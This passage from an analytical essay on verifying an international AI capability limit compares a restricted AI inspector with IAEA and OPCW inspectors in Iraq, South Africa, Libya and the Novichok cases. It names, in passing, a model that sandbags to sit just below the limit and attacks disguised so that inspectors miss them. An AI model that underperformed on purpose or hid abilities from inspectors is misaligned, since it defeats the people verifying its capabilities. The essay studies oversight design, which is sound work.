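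Referring some cases to an exempt model seems the best compromise for a hacking limit. Most verdicts depend on results that an inspector that complies with the limit can score, so the exempt model would mainly settle disputes about disguised code. The arrangement is less suitable for a limit on research ability, because the ordinary inspector may not know which ideas to refer.

### What the limit does to the gap

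A limit that everyone obeys keeps the inspector from falling further behind in the abilities the limit covers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the limit caps general ability and the best models have just reached it. The states choose an inspector that is four months behind, which is 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index if the best models had been improving by 15 points a year. After 12 months of certification, the inspector starts work still 5 points behind, instead of the 20 it would have been without the limit. By the time the states choose its successor, open-weight developers may have reached the limit too, and the gap to lawful systems could close.

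The limit would also bring lawful systems closer together. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. This was one company over one week, but it suggests that developers facing a limit will shift their resources to work that is still allowed, so many could end up just below the limit.

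Models that close to the limit are hard to classify. Distinguishing one that breaks into the network in 0.6% of attempts from one that succeeds in 0.7% takes about 70,000 attempts, if the states want no more than a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. That requires far more computing time than the 430 attempts calculated earlier took, though not a more capable inspector. Having many models near the limit also helps a violator, because a powerful model that sandbags to just below the limit would look like everyone else's.

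The inspector has to stay at or below the limit unless the states exempt it, so it can't catch up with that violator, and the gap grows for as long as B goes undetected. If B secretly continues to improve by 15 points a year, its hidden model will be 30 points above the limit after two years. If secrecy halves B's speed, the model will still be 15 points above the limit.

A and B would then depend less on examining the model and more on finding the chips that trained it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and are unsure how easily states could find a data centre that small. Continuing to advance for years would probably take many more chips, and more power and staff to run them. So B's project should become harder to hide as its model moves further beyond what the inspector can understand.

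## How nuclear and chemical inspectors coped with knowing less than those they inspected

In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear project, partly on a site that inspectors from the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, visited regularly. The IAEA had no specialists in the centrifuges Iraq was trying to build. The OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, later had to deal with nerve agents that were missing from the treaty's lists. Both organisations have often known less than the states they inspected, so their history is some evidence on whether A and B's inspector can cope with the same disadvantage.

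### Why inspectors missed Iraq's enrichment work

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and a uranium bomb needs highly enriched uranium. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five member states give up nuclear weapons, and had agreed to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA.

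In November 1991, the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the IAEA had regularly inspected Iraq's declared facilities before the Gulf War and reported no significant diversion of material (Hansard, 1991). Iraq had evaded the inspections by doing much of its work in buildings it hadn't declared. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004) explains that governments had expected treaty members to keep their promises, so the IAEA's job was only to check what they declared. Baute ran the agency's Iraq office and had reason to defend the IAEA, but Hogg described the same gap.

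Even if every inspector had been an enrichment expert, they would have visited the same declared buildings and measured the same uranium, so the narrow mandate explains most of the failure. Poor use of information made it worse. The European press often discussed Iraq's centrifuge programme. The United States knew that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was secretly producing refined uranium ore, but the IAEA did not.

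After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and question anyone. Iraq's first declaration that April listed 23 buildings at its main nuclear site but left out its electromagnetic enrichment plants and weapons development sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Once the inspectors had access, their lack of expertise began to matter. Kelley (2023), who helped lead the IAEA Action Team that inspected Iraq, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that he thinks the team might have accounted for Iraq's declared uranium without outside help. But he is almost certain it would not have found the enrichment plants without satellite images and American specialists. Iraq had therefore benefited from both the inspectors' limited access and their lack of expertise, and fixing only one would probably have left the plants hidden.

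### Borrowed specialists

Most of the centrifuge inspectors came from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. They had followed Iraq's purchases for years and looked for the serial numbers of machines they knew suppliers had delivered. Only specialists could work out which machines mattered, but anyone could then check a serial number against a list. A and B could divide the work the same way, with experts choosing what to look for and a weaker inspector looking for it.

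The Action Team also needed expertise unrelated to bombs. It brought in an American dam engineer to judge whether a construction site near Mosul concealed nuclear work, and French military divers to search the Tigris for the cooling pipes of a rumoured reactor. Neither found anything suspicious. Some of the best evidence came from Iraq's own safety department, whose fire protection reports covered every site in the programme.

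Ordinary records also helped in early 2003, when the United States claimed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Inspectors read the trading company's files and found that the specifications exactly matched the casing of an Italian rocket. The tubes were also much cheaper than the United States had assumed. Settling the question mainly required recognising a legitimate product, which suggests that a restricted inspector could sometimes clear a suspicious file by identifying its innocent use.

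An inspector may also rule out one hazard without identifying what it has found. In Libya, two nuclear inspectors visited a biological weapons plant and could say that it wasn't a nuclear facility, but couldn't assess its real purpose. Their finding would be enough for an agreement that covered only nuclear weapons.

Borrowed specialists can also serve the country that sent them. Almost all the early American inspectors in Iraq belonged to the US intelligence community. UNSCOM, the UN commission that ran the wider weapons inspections, allowed some missile inspectors to plant sensing devices unrelated to their mandate. In Kelley's view this damaged UNSCOM's reputation beyond repair, and the UN replaced it with a new body. If A supplied the specialists or the frontier model for inspections in B, B would have good reason to worry about the same thing.

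Expertise did not prevent false alarms either. Inspectors wrongly accused Iraq on the basis of samples contaminated at the IAEA, which later introduced strict procedures to prevent this. When French specialists copied computer drives in 2003, they made two copies of each drive, computed a fingerprint of the contents, and left one copy with the Iraqis under seal. This protected Iraq against another kind of error, because Iraq could have proved it if the inspectors had altered their copy. B could ask for the same protection without letting any evidence leave the data centre.

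### When access outweighed better technology

The IAEA returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites by March 2003. It told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States, which had far more satellites and analysts, reached the opposite conclusion. After it invaded, its own investigators, the Iraq Survey Group, confirmed almost everything the IAEA had reported.

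The IAEA's work in Iraq is probably the best historical evidence that an inspector with good access can do better than a more capable observer without it. The IAEA had databases of Iraq's sites, equipment and staff from earlier inspections, and its inspectors could visit a building instead of guessing its purpose from above. Baute says that during the four years without inspections, satellite images were far from enough to establish whether nuclear work was taking place. But by 2003 Iraq was cooperating in the hope of preventing a war, and the inspectors could compare what they saw with more than a decade of earlier work. A new inspector facing a hostile AI developer would have neither that cooperation nor those records.

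Even this inspectorate sometimes lost its knowledge. Most of the Action Team left at the end of 1993, and their replacements had to rebuild the team's knowledge. The IAEA lost its files on daily inspection work in South Africa, and in 2008 someone shredded some of the files that had been found again. A and B plan to wipe their inspector after every job, which would deliberately cause the same loss. They could keep general lessons, such as a list of disguises that had fooled the inspector, but B would have to agree that each lesson revealed none of its secrets.

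### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1997, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can accept in addition to their existing safeguards agreement. It requires them to provide more information and lets inspectors visit more places. Baute thinks inspectors with these powers would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Iraq's main nuclear site. This is plausible, because those buildings stood on a site inspectors already visited.

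A former IAEA statistician's account from PNNL, a US government laboratory, describes Iraq, South Africa and North Korea as important in the early development of these stronger inspections. The changes mostly let inspectors see more, and did not require them to understand nuclear weapons as well as a weapons designer does.

However, inspectors may hardly ever use a right they have. The IAEA could already demand a "special inspection" before 1997, but Kelley counts only two minor uses in about fifty years. Romania invited inspectors in 1992 after admitting a violation, and North Korea refused them in 1993. Demanding access from an unwilling state risks a diplomatic crisis, so the IAEA prefers informal visits that both sides can call voluntary. Under A and B's agreement, the inspector examines every new model, so it doesn't have to accuse anyone to get access.

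Wider access also helps less when the evidence looks ordinary. A Malaysian company made centrifuge parts for Libya, and the exporters described them as ordinary machine parts. The company handled no nuclear material, so the IAEA's inspections didn't cover it. Customs officers could have seen the parts, but they weren't trained to recognise centrifuge components made of plain aluminium or steel. An AI inspector reading an attack disguised as a backup tool is in much the same position as those officers.

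The focus on nuclear material continued to cause trouble after Libya gave up its weapons programme. Inspectors found furnaces in missile factories that Libya could have adapted to melt uranium for a bomb. The IAEA soon removed the factories from its routine inspections because they processed no nuclear material. That rule was easy to check, but it excluded equipment that could have helped make a bomb.

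### Why some inspectors must not learn how a bomb works

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to help any other member state make nuclear weapons, and the other members promise not to seek or receive such help. Showing a bomb design to an inspector from a state without nuclear weapons could break both promises. The IAEA's staff come from more than a hundred such states and have no security clearance. Kelley says the IAEA's founding statute also forbids it to spread weapon designs.

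Most IAEA inspectors therefore have to remain ignorant of the one field where not knowing enough could make them miss a violation. Kelley proposes a standby group of cleared inspectors from the five nuclear-weapon states.

In early 2004, after Libya revealed that Pakistan had supplied it with drawings of a nuclear device, the IAEA sent one French and one American weapons engineer to study them. The engineers had a single day before the United States and Britain took custody of the drawings. They used what they learned to list the machine tools and explosives Libya would need, then visited about twenty facilities to look for them. Publicly, they said only that the drawings showed parts "consistent with an implosion nuclear weapon", and that the IAEA couldn't judge whether the device would work.

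A and B could copy the second step by having cleared specialists study a dangerous technique and list less sensitive signs of it for the restricted inspector to look for. The list would still reveal some sensitive information, though less than the technique itself would.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA considered a different approach in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. They wanted inspectors to confirm reductions in weapons material without learning anything about the weapons. Engineers built and tested "information barriers", in which a machine handled the secret measurements, made the decision and showed inspectors only the result. This is close to what A and B want from an AI inspector. The three parties declared the programme a success but never used it. According to Kelley, the United States and Russia might have tolerated small leaks to each other, but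 they considered leaks to inspectors from other countries too risky.

### Counting uranium in South Africa

South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. In 1993 it revealed that they had existed and invited the IAEA to verify that they were gone. It had destroyed most of the records along with the weapons. The agency had one cleared weapons engineer on its staff, Kelley, whose part of the work took about 30 days in the field. Other inspectors spent hundreds of working days on the uranium.

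They could do that work without understanding bombs because enrichment doesn't create or destroy uranium-235. Whatever goes into the plant has to come out in either the product or the waste. If F, P and W are the masses of uranium in the feed, product and waste, and each x is the share of uranium-235, then

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W, with F = P + W.

Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) and enriched some of it to 90%. If the waste contained 0.30% uranium-235, the plant must have produced about 458 kg of highly enriched uranium. An inspector who found only 400 kg would know that about 58 kg was missing, even without knowing what the state had wanted the uranium for.

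The same example shows why the job took so long. If the plant's records put the waste at 0.35%, the calculation gives about 403 kg instead. A small error in measuring old waste could hide about 55 kg, enough for a bomb. Inspectors call this the completeness problem, because they must show that the state has declared everything. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was accounted for and in peaceful use, and it was still analysing some of the waste in 2012.

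The agency had much less evidence about the weapons themselves. Kelley says South Africa's statements about them proved true "as far as could be determined". Uranium accounting made up for some of that uncertainty, because nobody can rebuild a uranium bomb without the uranium.

The IAEA agreed not to ask who had supplied South Africa's programme or how the military would have delivered the weapons. South Africa feared prosecutions and the exposure of military secrets, and the inspectors could do without the answers. B may also have secrets that it can keep without weakening the inspection.

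### Nerve agents missing from the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine much of what states must declare and inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous. The lists had not changed since the treaty took effect in 1997, even though people had written for years about another group of nerve agents, the Novichoks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Controlling Novichoks after Salisbury* (2019) attributes them to a Cold War Soviet programme.

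The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, considered Novichok nerve agents in 2011. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, says the board could not verify the published claims, which contradicted one another. The board had skilled chemists but lacked reliable information, and the governments that may have held it had reasons to keep it secret.

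In March 2018, someone used one of these agents to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The OPCW collected its own samples and sent them to several laboratories it had designated for this work. Working independently, the laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. They could do this even though the chemical was not in any of the schedules, because chemists can identify a molecule from measurements.

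Laboratories and inspectors can also compare a sample's measurements with the OPCW's reference database, but it is useful only for substances it contains, and new entries take time. The OPCW's *Report of the Forty-Ninth Meeting of the Validation Group* (2019) describes a procedure in which specialists in each technique evaluate new data before the OPCW considers adding them. Governments approved data on the new agents in March 2021 and March 2022, three and four years after the poisoning.

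The OPCW asked the advisory board for help in May 2018. In July the board recommended considering changes to the schedules and urged governments to share what they knew, so that the laboratories would be ready for another incident. Only Russia publicly acknowledged sending anything, and it sent published papers and patents. Many governments feared that sharing more would help others make the agents. A shared AI inspector could face the same shortage of information, because the states that know most about a new attack have good reasons to keep what they know out of the inspector's library.

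### How broad a list should be

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two broad families of chemicals to Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019) records that nobody had proposed adding new families of nerve agents before. Kelle estimates that the two families cover at least 300 billion possible molecules, most of which nobody has made. Russia criticised the proposal for including chemicals that might not be very toxic. Russia's own proposals named far fewer molecules within these families, but added other groups.

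The member states adopted the joint proposal and a revised Russian one on 27 November 2019. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019) called this the first update to the list. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2019), 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning.

In August 2020, about ten weeks later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW's analysis found another nerve agent that was missing from the schedules, even though they listed hundreds of billions of chemicals. The agent combined features of several chemicals that the states had just added.

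The poisoning was still illegal because the treaty also contains a general ban. Under it, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and amount fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers new molecules, although routine inspections may not.

A general ban takes longer to become outdated, but it doesn't make violations any easier to recognise. It is easiest to apply after an attack, when the victims' injuries have shown that the chemical is toxic and what someone wanted it for. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar chemical in a factory has to work out both its toxicity and its intended use.

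A and B's limit on break-ins has a similar advantage because it applies however a model attacks the test network. But applying a general rule such as "no material intended to teach hacking" to disguised attacks in B's training data would require the inspector to judge B's intentions. The states could use a list for routine searches and the general rule for anything the list missed, as the Convention does.

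### Who inspects under existing treaties

Researchers at an Uppsala University workshop examined how arms control treaties choose their inspectors. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, analysed 99 verification mechanisms from agreements made between 1959 and 2015.

| Who inspects | Agreements between two parties | Agreements among several parties |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
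| A body created by the treaty | 5% for both kinds of body together | 26% |
| An existing outside body | | 21% |

These percentages are shares of mechanisms rather than agreements. One agreement can contain many mechanisms, so a few detailed agreements could account for many of the 61 in the two-party column. The study did not measure whether one kind of inspector caught more violations than another.

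Two parties to an agreement usually inspect each other. When the United States and the Soviet Union did this, each knew about as much as the other, since both built missiles, but their checks could still be very simple. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked that no truck leaving it carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Missile experts might have learned much more inside the factories, but inspectors only needed to check what left through the gate to verify the treaty.

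A shared AI inspector is closer to a treaty body than to a team sent by one side. In a challenge inspection, one party can demand a check. Treaty bodies and existing outside bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the dataset, although they accounted for only about a fifth of all mechanisms. An outside body may make an accusation look less partisan, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues say states tend not to request these inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. They suggest that unusual computer activity should trigger an inspection automatically.

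The two groups used the same dataset but gave different advice. Chennery and colleagues would start with agreements between two parties in which governments oversee AI laboratories, and prepare an international body for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation that relies mainly on continuous remote monitoring. The data show how states have arranged inspections, but they can't show which approach would work for AI.

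### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most important difference is that nuclear inspectors can measure the material a bomb requires, while AI ability has no equally direct measure. A kilogram of highly enriched uranium doesn't behave differently during an inspection, and its uranium-235 content is the same whoever measures it. A state also can't design a uranium bomb that needs no uranium. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) concludes that counting computing power can provide a warning but can't measure what a model can do.

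Uranium accounting also works because material can't be in two places at once. When the United States removed Libya's centrifuges, Libya no longer had them, but the inspectors had no way to establish whether it had kept a copy of the weapon drawings. A model's weights are more like the drawings, because B could hand over a forbidden model, delete it in front of an inspector and still have another copy elsewhere.

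Weapons also change more slowly than AI. The OPCW's schedules remained usable for 23 years without an amendment, and South Africa's weapons programme lasted about two decades. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Adding known nerve agents to the Convention took 27 months, longer than even the longest of these cycles. Inspectors had years to learn how Iraq's programme worked, but the models that an AI inspector learned about in its first year might be obsolete by its third.

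Chemical weapons are in some ways a better comparison than nuclear weapons, because a chemist can design a new agent that isn't on an existing list, much as a developer can disguise an attack in a new way. But a laboratory can identify an unfamiliar molecule by measuring its structure, then test how toxic it is. The nearest equivalent for an AI inspector is to run an unfamiliar program on the test network, but this test fails if the program hides its behaviour there.

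Many legitimate activities also look like the forbidden one. Daley contrasts missile silos, which have few other uses, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large training cluster is as visible as a silo but has almost as many uses as a fermenter, so an inspector may find it easily and still have to judge what it is being used for.

A and B can't learn from this history how much of this uncertainty to accept. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so enforcing a complete ban on nuclear tests required on-site inspections. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that these numbers came from each government's decision about how much risk to tolerate, not from a technical calculation. The two governments failed to agree on a complete ban, and the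 treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

The 1963 treaty was easier to verify because it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect, but this let both countries continue them. A and B could make a similar compromise by limiting hacking ability, which their inspector can test, and leaving out AI research ability, which it may be unable to judge.
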